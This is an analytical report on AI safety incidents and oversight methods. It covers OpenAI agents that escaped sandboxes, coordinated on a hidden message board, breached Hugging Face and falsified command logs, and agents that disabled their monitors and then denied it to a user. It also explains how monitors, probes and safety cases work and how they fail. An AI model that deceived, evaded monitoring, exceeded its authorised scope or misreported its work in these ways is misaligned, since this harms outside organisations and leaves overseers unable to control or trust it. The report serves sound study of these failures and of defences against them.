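| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June is the most troubling of these. A monitor worked, a person received the alert, and investigators identified the right tests and even the message board. The company then let the tests continue, so higher recall would have changed nothing that day. By the time of the next alert, the leaders who needed to know what the first responders had learned about the board still hadn't heard it.

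The repair of 5 and 6 July failed for a different reason. It closed the routes that agents had used, but some of the agents came from a model that was in training while the earlier message board was active, and they soon built another board in a new way. Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July, one day after the tests resumed. All three dated alerts also came on weekends, when most of the people who could stop the agents work less but the agents do not slow down.

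Hugging Face caught the break-in. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced three days later that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, though it didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July concerned other activity, in which agents were gaining control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI went public the next day, five days after Hugging Face, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out.

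The victim contained the attack about two days after the first intrusion, and the company whose agents carried it out took nine days to learn that it was responsible.

### What METR found in the agents' transcripts

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

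Those agents were supposed to be isolated from one another in 1,200 separate sandboxes. But the sandboxes all got their packages from the same server, and agents used it to share what they had learned. If the sandboxes had been independent, one agent's discovery would have helped only that agent.

The agents also divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and its recruits persuaded other agents to risk ruining their own tasks by running experiments that would produce information for the group. To a monitor that read one transcript at a time, this would have looked like an agent sabotaging its own work for no obvious reason.

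According to OpenAI's report, the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers for any of their tasks. They didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

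In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, then joined because they thought it would help their peers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, described an agent that "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Both descriptions can be true, since an agent can know that it has no permission without wanting to cause damage. Refusals were rare, and more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack started quickly took part.

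The two reports conflict on whether agents' tampering reached the logs that monitors see. Agents developed a way to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set. All the examples they saw were small tests. The outside researchers had taken these transcripts, which OpenAI supplied, to be the authentic record. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs.

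If the researchers are right, a monitor that examined only actions could have been misled, though it might have spotted the agents setting up the falsification. The chain of thought was more reliable in this case. Agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer and made little attempt to disguise their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to grade it in training. But OpenAI had not switched on the misalignment monitors that read this reasoning.

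### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the staged monitoring system it built afterwards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of this result.

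The monitors would plausibly have raised an alert, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But the replay is weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew what it was looking for and had already used hindsight to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour in old records. Recorded agents also can't react to being monitored. And replaying one attack doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce on an ordinary day.

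According to OpenAI's chronology, after the server was rebuilt, the agents first connected to the internet just after midnight on 8 July. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that first connection would have given about 76 hours' warning. The replay's figure was "more than 30" hours, so OpenAI was probably measuring from a later and more serious escape on 9 July. Even 30 hours would have been plenty of time to stop the tests, if the person who received the alert had decided to.

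Switching on the monitors OpenAI had in July might not have been enough. When METR and Redwood attacked that version of the system, they found that it reviewed an agent's work only when the agent handed back control. An agent that kept going could postpone its review indefinitely, and the ExploitGym agents were unusually persistent. METR originally described every weakness as fixed in its summary of the exercise, but amended the summary on 29 October. OpenAI says most of the weaknesses are fixed and one repair is still under way.

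OpenAI tested two other safeguards after the event. When a model was given the instructions that OpenAI's Codex product normally provides, its tendency to attack outside infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by more than 99 per cent. Auto-Review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tried. These preliminary results come from the company's own experiments, but they suggest that customers' agents had protections that its most dangerous tests lacked.

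The changes since July have mostly dealt with containment and response. OpenAI now runs high-risk agents in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it has removed the package server from that environment. It is also building tools to halt a whole class of tests at once. According to OpenAI, the system cards for GPT-6.2, a later model, include tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, which nobody could have tested for in May without anticipating the message board.

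### July 2026: Anthropic's models breach three organisations

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency named the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic uses internally, and reported that the tests dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

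Here too, tests meant to measure a danger had caused real harm, and containment was the layer that failed. A misconfigured test is mainly the company's mistake. A model told to attack a practice target may have no information showing that the system in front of it belongs to somebody else, and training it to respect boundaries won't help if it misidentifies that system as within them. A monitor that compares the addresses an agent contacts with a list of approved targets would catch the error regardless of how the model identified the system.

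The earliest of these tests took place about three months before the disclosure. Anthropic then paused many tests with internet access and began monitoring others in real time. Real-time monitoring matters more in cybersecurity tests than in most work, because the model has been told to attack something, and if it attacks the wrong target, the damage starts immediately.

### 20 September 2026: an escape flagged in 15 minutes

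On 20 September a model in one of OpenAI's training runs exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated, and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

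In September, containment failed again, two months into a programme to improve it, but this time detection made up for the failure. Detection took less than twenty minutes, whereas in July twelve days passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's discovery of what they had done there.

The improvement is partly due to where the escape happened. The 20th was a Sunday, and under the paging rules OpenAI described in October, an alert about almost any other kind of work would have waited until Monday or paged nobody. The case shows how well the system can work under the best conditions, with one agent, one unusual connection and somebody on call.

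### September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that month OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives a slightly different reason, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

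This is the only one of the seven cases in which testing before release kept a problem away from customers. It is an encouraging contrast with GPT-4o, where OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from its testers. The decision in 2026 was easier, though, because the test results themselves were apparently bad, whereas in 2025 a few experts had only a vague feeling that the measurements contradicted.

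Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether cancelling the release was a good decision or a false alarm, because customers will never use this version of the model and find out how often it would have deceived them. Shelving a release also protects only the people who would have received it. A company can keep using such a model for its own research, where the model may have access to more sensitive systems than any customer would give it.

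Two released models passed OpenAI's tests and then weakened its monitoring within the same week. Engadget suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI didn't release, must have been much more deceitful than the released models, since even those misled people in October. That doesn't quite follow, because a model can behave better or worse in a particular job than it did in tests.

### October 2026: agents switch off their monitors

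Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work inside OpenAI. The details come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

On 3 October a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there. When a misalignment monitor held up the work, the agent decided that the rule didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A subagent handling part of the job agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the alerts off. The subagent removed every recipient from the alert list and set the system to save results only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor kept recording problems, but its alerts no longer reached anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

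Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a subagent, it softened this instruction to keeping the monitor "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents then took the phrase as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. Astra didn't mention any of this when it reported the work was done. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra said it hadn't.

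In the first case, the agent started with the correct reading of the Slack rule and then abandoned it, so an innocent misreading doesn't explain its behaviour well, but deliberate evasion isn't established either. OpenAI says "we don’t yet have a satisfying explanation" and wants to know whether its models don't understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to escape it. It plans to use paired evaluations, which could, for instance, give a model the same task twice, once with a monitor in the way and once with an ordinary logging tool. A model that removed both equally often would have a different fault from one that removed only the monitor. OpenAI will also rerun the agents from the same point and examine their internal activity.

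OpenAI had several layers of protection across these two cases: a monitor, a list of people to alert, an automatic test that the monitor was present, an explicit instruction to leave it alone, and a user who thought to ask. But an agent had permission to edit the alert list in one case, and both the monitor and its test in the other. Safeguards that one agent can change in a single session will all fail together if that agent makes a bad decision, so they offer little more protection than one. The instruction failed because an agent rewrote it while passing it on, and the user's question failed because she asked only the agent responsible.

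OpenAI already required Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex and expected it to block attempts to get round security measures, but it evidently let these through. OpenAI has since given it specific instructions about monitoring. Neither case received the highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and no automatic control stopped either agent.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI described both cases publicly on 20 October, a little over two weeks after the first. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. In those cases, OpenAI was still monitoring the agents but not the software they had launched. The company now intends to require a safety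 case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

### Why the cases can't give a miss rate

| Case | What failed | What caught it or made it public | How long it took | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Automated tests and the A/B test; OpenAI overruled its expert testers | Users' complaints | Two days to a temporary fix, four to the rollback | Behaviour problems can block a launch |
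| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Claude's refusals | Anthropic's monitoring | Noticed after the campaign had begun; public about two months later | Account bans and new classifiers |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Sandboxes, and the response to earlier alerts; misalignment monitors were off | Hugging Face | Two days for the victim to contain it, nine for OpenAI to make the link | Stronger isolation and much wider monitoring |
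| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Containment of the tests | Anthropic's disclosure | About three months from the earliest tests | Fewer tests with internet access, and real-time monitoring |
| Training escape, 20 September 2026 | Network isolation | OpenAI's monitors | 15 minutes, then three more to a human review | A pause in training and tighter containment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No known failure of a check | Tests before release | Before any customer used it | OpenAI shelved the release |
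| Weakened monitors, October 2026 | Auto-Review, and safeguards the agents could edit | OpenAI's disclosure | About two weeks to disclosure | Specific rules for Auto-Review |

Companies' own checks caught three of the seven failures in the table, but that doesn't show how often they catch failures in general. Calculating a miss rate requires the number of harmful episodes and the number missed, and the public record contains neither.

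Suppose two companies each have 1,000 harmful episodes in a year, and monitors stop 900 at the first company and 100 at the second. Each company publishes five cases, including four that its monitors missed. Anyone calculating the miss rate from the published cases would get 80 per cent for both companies, but the true rates are 10 per cent at the first and 90 per cent at the second.

The table leaves out failures that nobody has noticed, because every case in it was eventually found by some check, user, victim or investigator. Others are reported late. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents discovered that they could write to an obscure German programming wiki, although their environment was supposed to let them only read the internet. They used it as a message board and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki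 to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) appeared on 7 September, so a list of incidents drawn up in August would have left this one out. Some incidents are presumably missing from the table now for the same reason.

Successes also go unreported, because there is usually no victim and nothing newsworthy when a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon or a monitor stops an agent before it reaches anything important. OpenAI has published the replay and the September escape, which both make its monitors look good, but not the detection rates needed to judge how typical those cases are.

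The record also depends on which companies choose to publish. Five of the seven cases come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. OpenAI now has a framework for reporting misalignment, under which it released the October cases, and its monitors watch many agents. A company that ran no such monitors, or kept their findings to itself, would have contributed no rows.

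## How do the checks make one another stronger?

Published incidents and the experiments on each kind of check suggest which checks might catch which failures, but the incidents can't show how often each check misses one. The ratings in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

| Failure | Red-teaming | Monitoring | Model internals | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known harmful request | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
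| A new attack | Strong if testers think of it | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A rare failure in long tasks | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Good behaviour only under test | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| An agent exceeding its authority | Partial | Strong if the monitor knows what the user allowed | Partial | Partial |
| Unmonitored activity | Weak | None | None | Strong |
| A company ignoring its own findings | None | None | None | Strong if assessors can see decisions |

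The ratings for known harmful requests overstate how much protection the checks provide. Developers often build static evaluations, monitors and probes from the same examples, so a request unlike those examples could get past all three.

Monitoring matters most in long tasks. OpenAI describes an internal model that was working on a public programming benchmark and had been told to post its results only on Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's rules, which called for a public post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox and found one. Earlier models had given up, so a test designed around them would probably have missed the problem.

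No check gets a strong rating against a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Such a model defeats red-teaming, monitoring can catch it only once it is doing real work, and readings of its internal activity are hard to interpret. A company therefore has to combine several pieces of weak evidence.

The bottom two rows depend on outsiders. METR and Redwood Research needed access to OpenAI's internal systems to estimate how much its monitors left out. Detectors don't help when a company doesn't act on what they find, as when OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests continue after the June 2026 alert. An outside assessor could catch that only by comparing the findings with the company's decisions, which OpenAI's current agreements mostly don't cover.

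### What can one check give another?

Suppose that in 40 runs, red-teamers get the billing agent to use a password it found. The company can turn the scenario into a static evaluation and train a probe on the agent's internal activity during those runs. It can also run its monitor on the transcripts. If the monitor flags 25 of the 40, the company learns that its recall on this fault is about 63 per cent, without losing any customer's records. OpenAI similarly tests whether its safeguards would detect and contain the failures that its auditor agents provoke.

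Red-teaming can also change how a monitor works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the previous version, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer. Testers found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, and in further red-teaming the rate of serious successful attacks fell by about half.

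Red-teamers can use alerts from real work to decide which situations to build. OpenAI used the failures of the long-running model to write new evaluations, and found that models that did better on these also behaved more safely in use. It also found that models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the original situations with a new monitor running. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It does not give a detection rate, and the model did not always attempt the same action in the recreated situations.

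OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day its staff linked the Hugging Face attack to their own agents. It had not applied the lessons from internal use to its cybersecurity evaluations, where the misbehaviour monitors were still off.

Evidence from inside a model helps to interpret a good score. Suppose the next billing agent misuses a password in 20 of 1,000 test runs, or 2 per cent. Its internal activity suggests that it suspected a test in 800 runs, and it failed 4 of those. It failed 16 of the other 200. Its failure rate is therefore 0.5 per cent when it suspects a test and 8 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in only 5 per cent of real tasks, the expected failure rate in real use would be

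0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 8% ≈ 7.6%,

nearly four times the test result. The 200 runs may simply have been harder, though. Suppressing the awareness and rerunning the same tasks, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, gives better evidence of cause. The correction can also go the other way, since all six models in OpenAI's study of warnings behaved better in real use than in the test.

Auditors can find activity that monitors don't yet cover. Once monitors cover it, the first alerts give red-teamers new scenarios to test. Auditors can also check whether the company fixed the problems found last year.

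### Rerunning real conversations with a new model

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI uses records of real use to test an unreleased model. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes identifying details and picks user messages at random. It deletes everything after each chosen message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and AI graders count the familiar kinds. If the graders find a fault in 10 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI predicts the same rate in real use. After release, it runs the same graders on real conversations to check the prediction.

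OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might come out as 15 or about 7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares the reruns with an older test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The reruns predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the older test did so in 7. When rates changed less, assuming that the new model would behave like the old one worked at least as well as the reruns.

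Models have trouble recognising the reruns as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of reruns as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of traditional evaluation tasks.

The only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the traffic it studied was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a web browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. Reruns would have exposed it before release. But the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The rate predicted from reruns was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the rerun environment and the real product. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

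Agents are harder to rerun because their work depends on files and services that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another model simulate the response to each command. The simulator gets the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to some services. The researchers showed a third model one real and one simulated session and asked which was real. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

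Reruns can't measure faults that occur less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a rerun of a million, so red-teamers still have to look for it. Old conversations also lack the requests that people won't make until a more capable model exists. And since a rerun replaces a single reply, it can't show where the conversation would have gone next.

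Reruns also share a weakness with chain-of-thought monitors, because the graders used in reruns often need the model's written reasoning to recognise deception. If a model stopped writing out its intentions, both checks would be weaker.

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private records, but they can rerun WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a rare one. Auditors could also use the same conversations to compare models from different companies.

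### Do probes and AI reviewers do better together?

Several teams have tested systems in which a probe handles the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to an AI reviewer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. When each detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones and the best AI reviewer caught 55 per cent. The probe used about a millionth of the computing power of a medium-sized reviewer.

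The researchers then had the probe score every conversation, sent those with the least certain scores to a reviewer, and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than either detector alone for the same amount of computing. Adding a reviewer that was worse than the probe still helped, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model they instructed to review requests.

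| Result | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks using published tricks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that escalate over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks newly disguised by an AI model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector is better at everything. In the combined system, the probe passes requests that score below one threshold, flags those above a higher one, and sends the rest to Flash. This system had a lower error score than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The score counts a false alarm about an ordinary request as ten times worse than a miss. The error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving. The researchers caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

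In Anthropic's experiments, human red-teamers tried to break the filters. They had eight target questions about weapons, and a serious success meant getting usefully detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Cost (first system = 100) | Serious successes per 1,000 attack queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
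| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier passing doubtful cases to a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe passing doubtful cases to a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system uses by far the least computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic. That second figure is close to an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful.

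The probe's score still counts after the probe passes a case on to the classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose positive scores mean harm, the system refuses anything above zero, and a request gets 3 from the probe and −2 from the classifier. The total is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75, so the system refuses. In a strict series of stages, the classifier's score alone would have decided the case, and the request would have been allowed. Averaging the scores therefore recovers some of the recall that a series loses.

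The evidence for better protection is weaker than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the last system and had one serious success. At the first system's rate, they would have had about 3.7, with a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Offline tests support the combination more strongly. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe and the classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Their scores were also less alike than those of two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for each pair using the same test data, which inflates the result slightly, but equal weights did almost as well.

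Other pairs of checks gain much less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper systems that score work against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one such system's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Both kinds of judge read the same text, while Anthropic's probe could also use the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. That may be why the probe added more, but the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

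### What keeps the checks different?

Sharing findings makes each check better but also makes the checks more alike. If a red team's 100 confirmed failures are used to train the model, the monitor and the graders of the next evaluation, all three will have the same gaps, because none was trained on failures the red team didn't think of. A company could use half of the failures to repair the model and a quarter to train the monitor, then keep the rest out of training to test both.

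Checks can't always be trained on separate data. Anthropic trained its probe on the same kind of data as its classifiers, with labels from another classifier, so any harmful request that the labelling classifier misjudged could have misled the probe as well. The probe still made somewhat different errors from the classifiers, so using different evidence can apparently make up for some of the overlap in training.

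Using another company's model as the monitor helps somewhat, but the two models may still make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, share more errors than others, which is a reason to use a different company's model. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

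The effect on an average of three forecasts is easy to calculate. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

Averaging cuts the variance by 67 per cent if the errors are independent, by 53 per cent if their correlation is 0.2, and by only 15 per cent if it is 0.77. Forecasting isn't the same as spotting a dangerous command, and these models are now old. Newer ones may be no better, since models tend to make more similar errors as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that harder questions explain little of that trend.

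A check is more independent if it reads a different source, such as the network log in the billing case, and the agent doesn't have permission to edit that source.

Having different people run the checks also helps. Nobody in Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme found an attack that made the third system in the table answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find attacks that worked universally, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the paid programme alone, it would have overestimated that system's safety. For the same reason, the people at a company who write a monitor's instructions shouldn't also choose the cases that test it.

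Tests stay independent only if developers don't use them to make choices. Suppose a company tries 20 monitors that all have a true recall of 80 per cent and whose results on a test of 100 harmful cases vary independently. Chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent on average. If the company reported that score, it would be announcing an improvement that doesn't exist. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe and avoided this problem by picking one on a first set of requests and reporting its results on a second. Some of the versions they didn't pick did much better on the second set, but reporting those would have meant using the test to choose.

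In their offline tests, Cunningham and colleagues included only attacks by red-teamers whose work had never been used in training. Keeping only individual prompts out of training would have been a weaker precaution, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

### When a company trains against its own check

Training a model to satisfy a check can destroy the check's value as evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has a tendency to deceive. A red team and a probe would each miss such a tendency 20 per cent of the time, independently, and neither raises false alarms. If both find nothing, the chance that the tendency exists falls to

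(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose the company had first trained the model to lower the probe's score. The model might have become more honest, or it might have learned to represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. In the second case, the probe finds nothing whether or not the model deceives people, so the red team is the only working check. The chance that the model is deceptive after two clean results is then (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or nearly 5 per cent. A company that still counted the probe would underestimate that chance about fivefold.

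Written reasoning carries the same risk, which matters because monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). OpenAI avoids the most direct form of the problem by leaving rewards unchanged when a monitor flags something.

Training against the monitors indirectly is harder to avoid. OpenAI tracks the monitors' flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is sensible, but a company that repeatedly adjusted its training until the flags stopped would be selecting both for models that behave well and for models that misbehave in ways its monitors can't catch. It could tell the two apart only with a check that hadn't influenced those decisions, such as a probe that the training team never sees or an outside audit with its own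 tests.

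## How does a company decide that its checks are enough together?

Before a model is used more widely, someone at the company must decide whether the evidence from all its checks is good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision in writing so that others can look for any step that fails. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

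### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the company in the billing case wants to put its repaired agent back to work. Its main claim might be that the agent can repair tests on the company's network without serious risk to customer records. Three sub-claims could support this:

- The agent rarely uses passwords that nobody gave it. The evidence is a red-team exercise.
- The sandbox blocks connections to the customer database. The evidence is a series of failed attempts to get through.
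- If the agent did reach the database, a monitor would raise an alarm and somebody would stop the agent before it copied much. The evidence is a set of drills.

The company then writes down what would defeat each sub-claim. The first fails if the agent behaved well only because it recognised the red team's trap. The second fails if someone changes the network settings after the test. The third fails if the logs leave out database logins or nobody is on call.

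Setting the argument out like this shows which weaknesses matter. If the sandbox blocks the database, the records are safe even from an agent that misuses passwords. But if the agent has permission to edit both the sandbox settings and the list of people who receive alerts, one bad decision defeats both the second and third sub-claims.

A safety case also applies only to a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment ranges from offering access through a company's own service to publishing the model for anyone to run. A safety argument for one kind of deployment doesn't carry over to another.

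The company must also define which harms its safety case covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The Hugging Face attack fell far below that threshold. OpenAI's safeguards address lesser harms too, but a safety case that covered only severe harm could be sound even if agents kept breaking into other companies.

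### Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models

Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI from inside, under negotiated limits on access. The four claims it is testing, which thezvi quotes, show what part of a real safety case might look like.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, rewards and records of interventions | Subversive behaviour that earned high scores |
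| Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion | Red-teaming | A model that recognises the tests, or a situation nobody tried |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Monitoring | Unmonitored work, or attempts the monitors miss |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of monitorability | A model that can plan without writing the plan down |

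A known difficulty with the first claim is that OpenAI doesn't lower a model's reward when a monitor flags its work, so detected misconduct can still earn a high score. To support the claim, Apollo would need to know how often that happened and whether it taught the model anything broader than cheating on particular tasks.

Whether the third claim is true depends on what counts as subversion. In October 2026, two of OpenAI's agents disabled monitoring while doing ordinary internal work. The claim is already false for those models if subversion means disabling a safeguard without permission. If it means deliberately trying to escape oversight, nobody knows whether the claim is true, because OpenAI has not established why the agents did it. An assessor has to settle the definition before looking at the evidence, or the company can choose one that excludes the awkward cases.

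The fourth claim matters most, because the third depends on it. Suppose a company starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that its model has attempted subversion during internal use, and its monitors raise no alarm. If they would have caught an attempt 90 per cent of the time and never raise false alarms, the suspicion falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the model can plan without writing anything down and the monitors would have caught only 30 per cent of attempts, the same clean monitoring record lowers the suspicion only from 10 per cent to (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9), or about 7 per cent.

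Evaluation awareness could undermine the second and fourth claims at once. A model that recognises a test may avoid subversion during it, and may also write out its reasoning more fully than it would in real use, making that reasoning look easier to monitor than it is. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the latest models, shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

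The claim about training is less exposed, because the rewards a model received are on record regardless of how it later behaves in a test. Apollo will report on the training claim separately and cover the other three in a second report. All four claims still depend on models and records that OpenAI selects. They also concern models that covertly work against their developers, so even if all four held, they would give no assurance about misuse or unintentional mistakes.

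### OpenAI's four layers and three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI set out how it combines its safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, lists four layers. Alignment training makes the model behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks it can reach. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring and response detect abnormal behaviour and let someone intervene.

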